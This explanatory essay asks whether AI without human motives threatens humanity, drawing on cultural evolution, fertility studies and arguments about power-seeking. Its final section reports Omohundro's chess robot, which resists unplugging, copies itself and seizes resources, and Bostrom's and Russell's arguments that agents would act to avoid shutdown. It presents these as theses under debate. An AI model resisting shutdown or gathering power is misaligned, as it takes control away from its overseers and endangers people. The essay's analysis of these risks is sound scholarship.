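# Machines with human-level intellect but no human motives: are they an evolutionary or existential threat?

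## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a large part of the intellectual work that people do, but they gained this ability without having ancestors that had to find food, win mates or keep their standing in a group. Since the 1860s, some writers have worried that such machines could displace humans, or replace them in deciding which ideas, habits and institutions survive. Others think these writers misunderstand evolution, machines, or both.

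A case from September 2026 illustrates much of the question. OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. By the end of the day, the news was largely about who deserved credit. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that the company denied any ties to other research, and Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, called the question of credit "murky". The people in the dispute had reputations to lose, while the system that found the solution had no career, colleagues to impress, children to provide for or need to eat.

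Mathematics is the most spectacular example of what machines can do, but ordinary paid work is probably a better measure of how far they have come. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave real freelance projects to AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor) and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. A product page from November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, puts that model at 41.3%, against about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. The human still did better on most of the projects. Fable 5.2 can also work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. So if human-level intellectual capacity means doing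 most intellectual tasks about as well as people do, whatever goes on inside the system, then machines are well past it in some kinds of work and short of it in others.

### Intelligence and motivation

In *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2019) defines intelligence as the ability "to do the right thing at the right time" when carrying on unchanged would be worse. This requires being able to perceive the context, being able to act, and having some way of connecting the two. The definition leaves out the ambition, pride and fear of dying that people tend to associate with the word "intelligent". Plants and thermostats both qualify. Most people would want the word to mean more than this, and Bryson has a separate term, "cognitive", for systems that can also learn new responses.

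The definition doesn't specify which thing is the right one. That depends on motivation, a lasting disposition to bring about some outcomes rather than others, which need not involve any feeling. A chess program shows that the same intellect can serve opposite motives. The program looks ahead through possible moves and gives each resulting position a score. If the sign of the score is reversed, the same search, at the same depth and speed, will look for the surest way to lose.

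In people, intellect and motives occur together because evolution built both. Psychologists have tried to list the motives. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) covers seven social ones: protecting oneself from violence, avoiding disease, belonging to a group, gaining status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for kin. Each addresses a problem that ancestral humans repeatedly faced. For instance, people without allies to share food and risk could not have produced enough calories for themselves and their offspring, and people whom others respected probably had better access to resources and mates.

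The researchers asked 15,915 people in 42 countries how far they agreed with statements such as "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position." On a seven-point scale, the first wave of respondents averaged 3.91 for status in Chile and 5.08 in mainland China. These were convenience samples of mostly young adults, so the country averages are rough. A questionnaire can show that people have a motive, but not that the motive evolved; the case for that rests on anthropology and biology. The list omits hunger only because it is limited to social motives. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* has a longer list of 15 kinds of goal, ranging from eating nutritious food to knowing where the fruit trees are in blossom.

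Bryson claims that drives like these come from our history as a species and would not appear in a machine just because it became intelligent: "No amount of intelligence in itself necessitates social competitiveness." A separate question, known as instrumental convergence, is whether a machine without these drives would still seek survival and resources as a means to its other goals.

### Selection without living things

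If machines lack these drives, it may seem odd to bring evolution into the matter at all. But natural selection asks for surprisingly little. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others.
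3. **Different rates of multiplication.** Some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

While these conditions hold, the population changes. Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open and noted that cultural inheritance would also suffice. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population.

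Lewontin's original wording required fitness, the expected number of copies or offspring a variant leaves relative to the others, to be heritable. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains that later versions dropped this requirement because it is enough for the trait itself to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has.

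Godfrey-Smith also shows why the third condition has to be about rates. Imagine two types of organism, each of which splits in two once and is then gone. Type A splits after one day and type B after two. Everyone leaves exactly two offspring, so a plain count finds no difference between them. To get each type's daily growth factor, λ, one solves

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A this becomes 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. For B it becomes 1 = 2/λ², so λ = √2, or about 1.41. After ten days a single A has turned into 1,024 and a single B into 32.

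This process doesn't require life, and anyone who used Facebook around 2010 has probably seen it happen. The site had no "share" button for text at the time, so people passed messages on by copying and pasting them. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traced thousands of these messages through more than 460 million posts. One began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it as their status for the rest of the day. About 11% of copies introduced a change, which provided variation. The rest were exact, and they passed on earlier changes, which provided inheritance. After someone replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours", for example, later copies on that branch kept the new wording.

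Some wordings also multiplied faster. Variants with a taunt along the lines of "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who are kind will" averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for variants overall. The most popular wording wasn't necessarily the fittest, since much of the difference in popularity could be luck. Adamic and colleagues found that a simple model, in which every post has the same chance of being copied, reproduces most of the uneven popularity they observed. The evidence for selection is that particular phrases, like the taunt, did better than their rivals in one message after another.

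A Facebook post has no motives, yet the taunt spread. But people did all the copying, so the posts that spread were the ones that got a reaction from them.

The posts are a small case of cultural selection, the spread or loss of ideas, practices and artefacts because people copy, teach or keep some more than others. Mathematical models of this process predate Facebook by decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats culture as a set of competing variants. Some variants, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others exploit human weaknesses. The photocopied chain letters that Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) collected for *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* threatened recipients with death if they broke the chain. Some version of the letter probably reached millions of people, though each copy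 needed a person to send it on.

Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. But who does the choosing matters a great deal in practice. In domestication, humans decide which variants reproduce to get the traits they want. Much of the worry about AI is that something else will take over that role.

### Two threats that are easy to confuse

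An evolutionary threat is the prospect that machines outcompete humans as a population, or that human needs stop determining which genes, ideas and institutions spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that natural selection among AIs may favour selfish traits, and that these AIs' advantages over people could eventually lead to humanity's displacement. But such a threat need not kill anyone. Human culture could flourish and still stop mattering much. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more elaborate and more widely available than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

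An existential threat is the prospect of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing power over its future. It does not have to involve one variant outbreeding another, as evolution does. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, gives two examples that do not: a nuclear war that leaves only a small remnant of humanity, permanently living at subsistence level, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

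The standard definitions of existential risk differ slightly from this one, and the difference matters for AI. Nick Bostrom's definition, as given in *Existential Risk*, covers two outcomes: "Earth-originating intelligent life" dies out too early, or it survives but permanently loses most of its potential to develop well. A machine civilisation would be intelligent and would have come from Earth. Greaves therefore accepts that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. A footnote relaxes the sentience condition, since machines without sentience might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. On the human-centred definition, the replacement would be existential whatever the successors were like, because humans would be gone. Some of the disagreement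 over whether AI is an existential threat may be about whether the threat is to humans or to intelligent life from Earth.

### The argument in five steps

Put together from several writers, the case for worry runs as follows.

1. Machines can match human intellect.
2. These machines lack human motives.
3. Human motives have so far kept culture and institutions tied to human needs.
4. Machines will do a growing share of the work of producing and selecting ideas, practices and institutions.
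5. So selection may come to run against humans.

Both sides use the second premise. Bryson finds it reassuring because a machine with no urge to dominate has no reason of its own to compete with anyone. In this argument, it is the source of the problem. When people choose a song, a school or a law, their hunger, their loneliness and their concern for their children influence the choice. A machine choosing on people's behalf would not be influenced by such things unless someone had built in a concern for them or it had absorbed one from human writing.

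Much of the argument depends on the third premise, and Kulveit and colleagues give it the fullest defence. They point out that about 70% of US economic output goes to consumer spending and about 60% pays for labour, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even harsh governments some reason to keep them educated and alive. Ideas that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited how harmful culture could become. Institutions served people, however imperfectly, because they could not run without them, so the premise is about dependence as much as motives.

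If that dependence ends, as the fourth premise supposes, so do the limits. No machine has to be hostile for this to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that their scenario involves no coordinated grab for power. So far, the conclusion is only an evolutionary threat. For the threat to be existential, the loss of influence must also become permanent, or people must end up unable to secure the basic resources they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think both outcomes are plausible.

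One of the two main replies is that culture escaped genetic selection long ago. People take vows of celibacy and use contraception, which is hard to explain if culture serves the genes, yet there are still about eight billion people. If ideas could stop serving genes without ending the species, perhaps they can also survive another change in what selects them. Bryson goes further and argues that the runaway intelligence people fear from AI is a good description of human culture since the invention of writing. Someone who gives this reply can accept the first four premises and deny that the fifth follows.

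The other reply is that institutions can govern these systems. People design them, own them and write the laws they operate under, so people can still decide how much of the selecting machines do and by what standards. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because the state that would have to do the governing would have little incentive to represent its citizens if it depended on taxes on AI profits.

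## How culture came to be seen as a second line of inheritance, 1863 to 2012

Anyone who says that culture escaped genetic selection has to explain how it could. Biologists worked out most of that explanation in the 1970s and 1980s. The worry about machines is much older, and it began with a writer who noticed that something without wants can still evolve through what humans want.

Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived there. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he wrote a dialogue about Darwin's theory for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. In June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

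In the letter, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent. He traces the pocket watch to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and says that if everyone switches to watches, clocks will go extinct as the great reptiles did. In place of natural selection, people build and improve the machines that serve them well and stop building the rest, so machines can survive without wanting to. Butler expects machines to overtake us eventually but to have no ambition, "no jealousy, no avarice". They would keep us much as we keep horses and dogs, and treat us kindly, because they would still need us to repair them and build their offspring.

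The letter is partly a joke. Butler imagines how much people would like to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", and he ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. But he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a scholar answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. The scholar argues that machines reproduce through people, just as red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system.

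This mechanism gives humans a good deal of protection, because a machine that nobody wants leaves no descendants as long as people do the choosing. Butler thought this would last until machines had reproductive organs, which he could hardly imagine. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture, which "still depends utterly on biological human beings", would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec called this a genetic takeover. The subtitle of his 1989 chapter *Human Culture*, "A Genetic Takeover Underway", suggests he thought it had already started.

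### Memes

By the time Moravec wrote, the idea that culture evolves in its own right was familiar, largely because of a chapter in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins argued that genes are special because they are replicators, meaning that copies of them multiply and some kinds multiply more than others. By that definition, tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots might be replicators too, because people copy them from one another. He coined the word "meme" for a replicator of this kind.

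The best non-human example of cultural transmission Richard Dawkins knew was the song of the saddleback, a bird. On one island off New Zealand, the males had about nine songs between them. P. F. Jenkins compared fathers with sons and found that songs did not pass from father to son. Young males learned them from males in neighbouring territories. Occasionally a bird miscopied a song, creating a new one that younger birds then learned accurately. The songs therefore had variation and inheritance, two of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and the differences between them did not come from genes.

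Some of Dawkins's colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete. An idea may spread because it appeals to people, they argued, but natural selection shaped the brains that find it appealing, so the full explanation must end in some advantage to genes. Dawkins agreed that genes built the brains but denied that this settled what would happen next. Once brains can imitate, he argued, the ideas that spread are the ones people copy, and the new evolution "will in no necessary sense be subservient to the old". The psychologist Susan Blackmore put this more bluntly in *The Power of the Meme Meme*, saying that memetic evolution can go ahead whatever its effect on the genes.

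Celibacy is the clearest case. A gene that made its carriers celibate would disappear almost at once, outside special circumstances such as those of social insects, but a habit of celibacy could still spread. Dawkins supposed, for the sake of argument, that marriage takes up time a priest could spend influencing his flock. If so, unmarried priests would recruit more boys to the priesthood than married ones would, and so pass on their way of life without having children.

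Memes are a neat idea but a rather poor scientific unit, because it isn't clear whether a symphony is one meme or several hundred, and people usually change an idea when they pass it on. The Facebook posts that Adamic and colleagues traced were copied unusually accurately because users copied and pasted them. Dawkins admitted that he was on "shaky ground" about the accuracy of copying. In the notes to the 1989 edition he wrote that his "designs on human culture were modest almost to vanishing point", and that he wasn't sure culture had what a form of Darwinism requires. He had mainly wanted to show that genes were not the only possible replicators. *Artificial Intelligence and Pro-Social Behaviour* (Bryson, 2015) still describes memes as a useful abstraction that nobody has managed to define or measure precisely.

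### Parents and peers

The geneticist L. L. Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman published a quantitative theory of cultural evolution in 1973, three years before Dawkins's book, so the mathematical work did not depend on memes. They borrowed their methods from population genetics but had to allow for people inheriting culture from almost anyone. Their theory inspired a subdiscipline, according to the Stanford News article *Q&A with Stanford's Marcus Feldman*.

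The Cultural Evolution Society distinguishes three routes of cultural transmission. Transmission is vertical when people learn from their parents, horizontal when they learn from their peers, and oblique when they learn from other members of their parents' generation, such as teachers. Human genes are transmitted only vertically. If culture were too, a habit that led people to have fewer children would dwindle along with the families that practised it. With the other two routes, such a habit can spread even while the people who practise it have fewer children than others.

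The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how much persuasion that would take. It has the same form as one of the cases in Alex Mesoudi's tutorial *Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission*, which follows Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book. In the model, as in that case, one route of transmission makes a trait more common and the other makes it less common.

Suppose some people hold a norm in favour of small families. They leave 0.7 times as many children as everyone else, and the children inherit the norm. If p is the share of adults who hold it, the share among their children is

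p′ = 0.7p / (0.7p + 1 − p).

When the children have grown up, each of them meets one other person at random. In a fraction h of the meetings between a non-holder and a holder, the non-holder converts. The new share is

p″ = p′ + h p′(1 − p′).

While the norm is rare, almost everyone a holder meets is a non-holder, and the two steps together come to roughly

p″ ≈ 0.7 × (1 + h) × p.

So a rare norm spreads if 0.7 × (1 + h) is greater than 1, which requires h above about 0.43. At h = 0.5, the norm grows by about 5% per generation at first and eventually reaches the whole population, even though it cuts its holders' births by 30%.

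Below the threshold, whether a norm spreads can depend on how common it is at the start. At h = 0.4, a rare norm dies out, but if something raises its share above about 22% of adults, it takes over, because each remaining non-holder is then fairly likely to meet a holder. At h = 0.2, it dies out whatever its starting share.

The takeover at h = 0.5 is also very slow. A norm that starts with 1% of the population needs about 70 generations, or nearly two thousand years, to reach half, whereas real fertility declines have taken decades. The obvious assumption to change is the single meeting per lifetime. With ten rounds of meetings per generation, the condition becomes 0.7 × (1 + h)¹⁰ > 1, which is met if about 3.7% of the relevant meetings end in a conversion. People who go to school, work in offices and watch television have far more than ten chances to pick up a norm from someone other than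 their parents.

### Why people would copy a costly norm

The model assumes that holders are persuasive. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson tried to explain why they might be. Their *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) set out what they called dual inheritance theory, in which people receive both genetic and cultural information, and each evolves and affects the other. A chapter on conflicts between the two covers the demographic transition, the fall in deaths and then births that has accompanied economic development.

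Irons's critique of the theory, *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, summarizes its starting point as the idea that imitation lets people adapt to a changing environment faster than genetic evolution could, and more easily than working everything out alone. But people have to decide whom to imitate, and one common rule is to copy those with high status.

The rule takes little effort to follow but is easy to misapply. The Overcoming Bias post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, which quotes at length from the pair's later book *Not by Genes Alone*, includes an experiment in which researchers asked people for their views on student activism. Some had first heard the opinion of an expert on the subject, and others that of an expert on the Ming dynasty. Both groups moved towards their expert's view by about the same amount. If prestige in one field sways opinion in another that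 easily, people may also copy a successful manager's family size, whether or not it had anything to do with the success.

Richerson and Boyd think something like this lowered birth rates. Modern economies have well-paid professional jobs that require a long education. People who put off marriage and children are more likely to get these jobs, and those who succeed then have more influence than most over what others believe. Beliefs that help people get these jobs therefore spread, and family size falls as a side effect. Richerson and Boyd cite as exceptions the Amish and the Hutterites, religious communities that have become fairly wealthy without having fewer children. Their customs limit the influence of outsiders, which fits the theory, although these communities differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

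Evolutionary biologists needed an explanation like this. Liu and Lummaa (2013) recount that Daniel Vining had challenged them in 1986 by observing that high-status families in modernising societies did not use their greater resources to have more children. If people had evolved to turn wealth into descendants, the rich should have had the most.

### Fourteen thousand Swedes

One way to defend the older view was to argue that small families could leave more descendants in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each, which could eventually lead to more descendants if the children do well and pass on the advantage. On this adaptive hypothesis, the small-family norm seems to reduce reproductive success only because biologists counted descendants over too few generations.

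In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson studied babies born alive at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, 13,672 people after exclusions. They used Swedish registers to find all of these people's recorded biological descendants up to the end of 2009. The babies' parents had 3.2 children on average, while the babies themselves grew up to have an average of 1.7.

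Comparing families in 2009 was awkward because some had got through more generations than others. The researchers therefore estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness as

F = Σ rᵢ vᵢ,

where the sum runs over all living descendants, rᵢ is the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member (0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild and so on), and vᵢ is the number of further children that the descendant could expect to have, given age, sex and children so far. For example, a granddaughter who can expect 1.2 more children adds 0.3. A daughter past childbearing adds nothing herself, but her children and grandchildren still count.

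Children from small families did better, as their parents presumably hoped. Compared with people from families of seven or more, those from families of one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, and they were considerably more likely to go to university. The gains were largest in families that already had high status. They lasted, though faintly, to the parents' great-grandchildren. Parental family size accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among the children and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

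None of this led to more descendants. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren from the smaller families were no more likely to survive or marry, and they did not have more children. If limiting family size increased the number of later descendants, cohort members with a middling number of children should have ended up with the most. Instead, the number of grandchildren and the estimated fitness both rose roughly in a straight line with the number of children, up to the largest families. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84.

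The results for status are less simple than Vining's challenge might suggest. Children of high-status parents had slightly more children of their own than children of unskilled workers did, mainly because fewer of the sons were childless. The evidence against the adaptive hypothesis is about family size. It is strong, but it is observational and comes from one region of a country with a generous welfare state and fairly equal incomes. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the mother's age and the parents' status, but parents who stop at two children may differ from parents who have seven in ways that no register records.

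Another explanation, from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, fits these findings better. People evolved to strive for wealth and status because, for most of human history, these reliably led to more surviving children. In a modern economy, there is almost no limit to how much parents can invest in a child's education and career, and nearly all children survive anyway. People still strive for wealth and status, but doing so no longer leads to more surviving children. Goodman and colleagues conclude that having a small family is probably a strategy for giving children a good social position, and that it results in fewer descendants.

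### Soap operas in Brazil

The Swedish registers show how small families affected later generations, but not where people got the idea of having them. Brazil provides something close to an experiment on that question. Its total fertility rate, roughly the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government never adopted a population control policy and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Meanwhile, television spread from 8% of households in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and the most popular programmes were the evening soap operas, or novelas, of the Rede Globo network.

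*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas that began to receive Globo's signal at different times. A 2008 version of the study found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under in 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999 had no children, and another 21% had only one. For that version, the researchers combined the dates of the signal's arrival with census data for 3,475 areas to estimate each woman's chance of giving birth in a given year between 1980 and 1991.

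Where the signal was available, that chance was 0.6 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 6%. Two extra years of schooling for the woman were associated with a difference of about the same size. The signal had no significant effect on women under 25. The reduction was 8% among those aged 25 to 34 and 11% among those aged 35 to 44, so women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later. The effect was larger in poorer and less educated households.

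It seems unlikely that Globo expanded first into places where births were already falling. Governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, and births fell only after the signal arrived. A signal in neighbouring areas made no difference to births.

The effect of the novelas is harder to show than the effect of television in general, and La Ferrara and colleagues call their evidence for it suggestive. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after the main characters of that year's novelas. The second-largest commercial network, which showed imported programmes that Brazilians did not generally see as realistic portraits of their society, had no significant effect on births. The decline in births was also stronger among women close in age to the leading female characters. But the novelas were also full of wealth, romance, working women and attacks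 on traditional values, and any of these might have changed people's plans more than the shortage of children on screen.

The novelas explain only a small part of the fall in Brazil's fertility rate. A 6% reduction from the 1980 rate of 4.4 children per woman is about a quarter of a child, and by 1991 the rate had fallen by 1.5. But the study is good evidence that the horizontal and oblique routes are real, and that strangers on a screen can influence even how many children people have. Nobody needed to want this outcome for it to happen. The military government had backed Globo to unite the country, and was more interested in populating remote areas than in family planning.

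### Genes and the leash

The best-known reply to all this came from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who said that genes hold culture on a leash. A culture that departs too far from people's evolved tastes and needs will lose its followers or its population. According to *A socio cultural anthropologist makes dual inheritance theory come to life*, a book review on ProSocial World, Richerson usually answers that there is a pretty big dog on the other end. His point is that culture can also influence genes.

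The idea that genes hold culture on a leash rests on what Boyd and Richerson called the argument from natural origins: natural selection produced the human capacity for culture, so that capacity must have raised people's fitness, and cultural behaviour should on the whole serve the genes. The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, used a simple model to show that these conclusions do not follow.

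An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that finding out for oneself what is good to eat brings a benefit of 3, minus 1 for the effort, for a net gain of 2. Imitators avoid the effort, and get 3 if the information they copy is up to date and 0 if conditions have changed since somebody last checked. When imitators are rare, they mostly copy people who have just checked, so they average more than 2 and multiply. As they become common, they increasingly copy each other, and more of what they copy is out of date. They stop increasing when two-thirds of it is current, because their average is then also 2. By that point imitation has spread through much of the population, but nobody is better off than before it existed.

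So selection can favour a capacity for culture even if culture does the species no good. Real people are cleverer than the imitators in Rogers's model, and Boyd and Richerson later showed that average fitness can rise if people copy when copying works and investigate for themselves when it doesn't. Culture has clearly helped humans spread over most of the planet. But Rogers's model shows that we can't infer from the origins of culture that any particular piece of it helps the genes spread.

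A better argument for the leash is that selection may eventually favor people who resist the small-family norm. Suppose that, in the small-family model, the norm has spread to everyone except a group that makes up 1% of the population and never converts. Its members have the old number of children, while everyone else has 0.7 times as many. The ratio of the group to the rest grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, each generation, so the group is half the population after 13 generations, or about 350 years. Some children can leave, as some Amish children do, and the group will still grow relative to the rest as long as fewer than 30% leave in each generation. The resistance could be genetic or come from a strict upbringing, provided that parents pass it on.

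The Swedish data contain a weak sign of this. Cohort members from families of seven or more had an estimated fitness 0.12 standard deviations higher than those from families of one or two, so children from large families tended to have more descendants. But all the early-life characteristics Goodman and colleagues examined, including family size, explained less than 2% of the variation in fitness. They had no genetic data, so they could not tell whether any of this tendency was genetic. They also cite studies in which selection appears to favour an earlier first birth in both sexes, in both traditional and modern populations. Natural selection continues in humans despite contraception, which has made differences in the number of children people choose to have more important now that few children die.

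Whether resistance to small families will spread depends on whether parents can keep passing it on despite the influence of everyone else. Recent work on low fertility has looked more closely at that influence. Denton, Kendal and Ihara (2023) argue that a population's age structure and class structure evolve together, in ways that depend strongly on how people pass on attitudes to family size and on the society in which they form those attitudes. A finding from the Swedish study may help explain why age matters. Descendants of high-status families had their first child a year or so later in most generations, so their lineages turned over more slowly even when they ended up about as large. In other models, people first come to value education, and a small-family norm then spreads in the conditions this creates. If education also lowers mortality, deaths should fall before births do, as they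 have in most countries.

None of these models predicts when higher fertility will return. The calculation with the 1% group assumes that the group's customs stay the same for 350 years, which is a strong assumption for any community in contact with others.

### What the precedent supports

This history is partly reassuring for anyone who worries that machines will separate culture from human reproduction, because that separation has largely happened already. Celibate orders have lasted for many centuries. Brazil's fertility rate fell by nearly two-thirds in forty years, and the population kept growing throughout. Humanity is not necessarily in danger when ideas stop serving genes, and Bryson is among those who use this precedent to argue against the more alarming forecasts about AI.

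It is a short precedent, though. In the small-family model, if the old number of children was just enough to keep the population steady, then once everyone adopts the norm, each generation is 30% smaller than the last, and after ten generations fewer than 3% of the original number remain. If the population had been doubling every generation, the same norm would only slow its growth. Most of the fertility decline so far began from high birth rates, which could fall a long way before populations shrank. Goodman and colleagues noted in 2012 that more than half the world's population already had fertility below replacement, so the period when fertility could fall without shrinking populations may be ending.

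The precedent also has a limit that matters more for machines. In all these cases culture spread behavior that reduced reproduction, but it still depended on human motives. Priests had to persuade boys. Swedish parents wanted their children to do well, and if Kaplan is right, natural selection produced that ambition. Brazilian women watched the novelas because they enjoyed them, and they could have changed their minds and had another child. A norm that made everyone who adopted it miserable would have had trouble spreading by any of the three routes, even if it barely reduced births.

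Dawkins's 1989 notes do mention computer viruses, which spread differently. His own hard disk had caught two in the previous year. People had written them, but computers copied them, whether or not the recipients liked them. Such a virus is a very crude piece of culture, and people still made every new design. If machines came to produce and select ideas as well as copy them, the small families of Sweden and Brazil would no longer be much of a guide, because human minds selected the ideas there.

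## Whether a mind without human drives would still seek power, 2008 to 2024

Ambition, boredom and love of their children influenced the people who chose the ideas in those cases. A machine need not have any of these motives, which Bryson finds reassuring. The main objection is that even without them, almost any task could give a machine a reason to compete with people.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) illustrated the objection with a chess-playing robot. The robot's goal is to play chess well, and it takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve that goal. It can't play chess while it is off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to take energy and matter, since these help with almost any goal and its own goal gives it no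 reason to avoid hurting people. Omohundro said it would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so someone would have to design a chess robot not to have them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls that a nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic, while some people at lectures stood up red in the face.

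### Any goal, similar means

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the worry into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant AI might do nothing with its brilliance except count the grains of sand on an island. The argument is short:

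1. Intelligence, in the relevant sense, is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
2. This skill can serve any end.
3. So an agent can be highly intelligent whatever its ends are.

Bostrom replies to the usual objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is worth wanting and then want it. He mentions David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but his thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs have some pull, a strong enough desire could outweigh them. Or the agent could be a superb planner that lacks the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around this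 preference, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

This claim concerns what is possible, so it is little help in predicting what people will build. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version that is closer to practice: if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The list has five items: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. The best-known illustration comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites for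 the remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A robot picks whichever action makes it most likely that the coffee arrives.
2. If someone switches the robot off on the way, the coffee will not arrive.
3. The robot can foresee this and can do something about it.
4. So, unless some other goal outweighs the coffee, the robot will act to stay on.

This argument does not depend on fear or a survival instinct, so Bostrom avoids the word "drive". He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return. People with very different aims still file one to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims.

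The argument is also weaker than it may look. A robot that valued obedience above fetching coffee would let people switch it off, and a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the cup. Bostrom therefore limits the claim about survival to goals that extend some way into the future. But it can be hard to say when a goal is finished. An agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might make them and then keep gathering resources to recount them, if checking has no downside for it and there is always a tiny chance of a mistake.

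### The argument from evolution

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the best-known reply in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that people conflate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our history. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain status and reproduce. But in their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, and like them it does not produce a drive to dominate. The survival instinct came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI's intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

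Other animals also support the distinction between intelligence and the drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest mate. LeCun and Zador suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and they add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

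The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, list Pinker with LeCun and Zador among those who suggest that the worry comes from imagining machines as people. Pinker also thinks the word "superintelligence", with its comic-book prefix, is incoherent, according to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*

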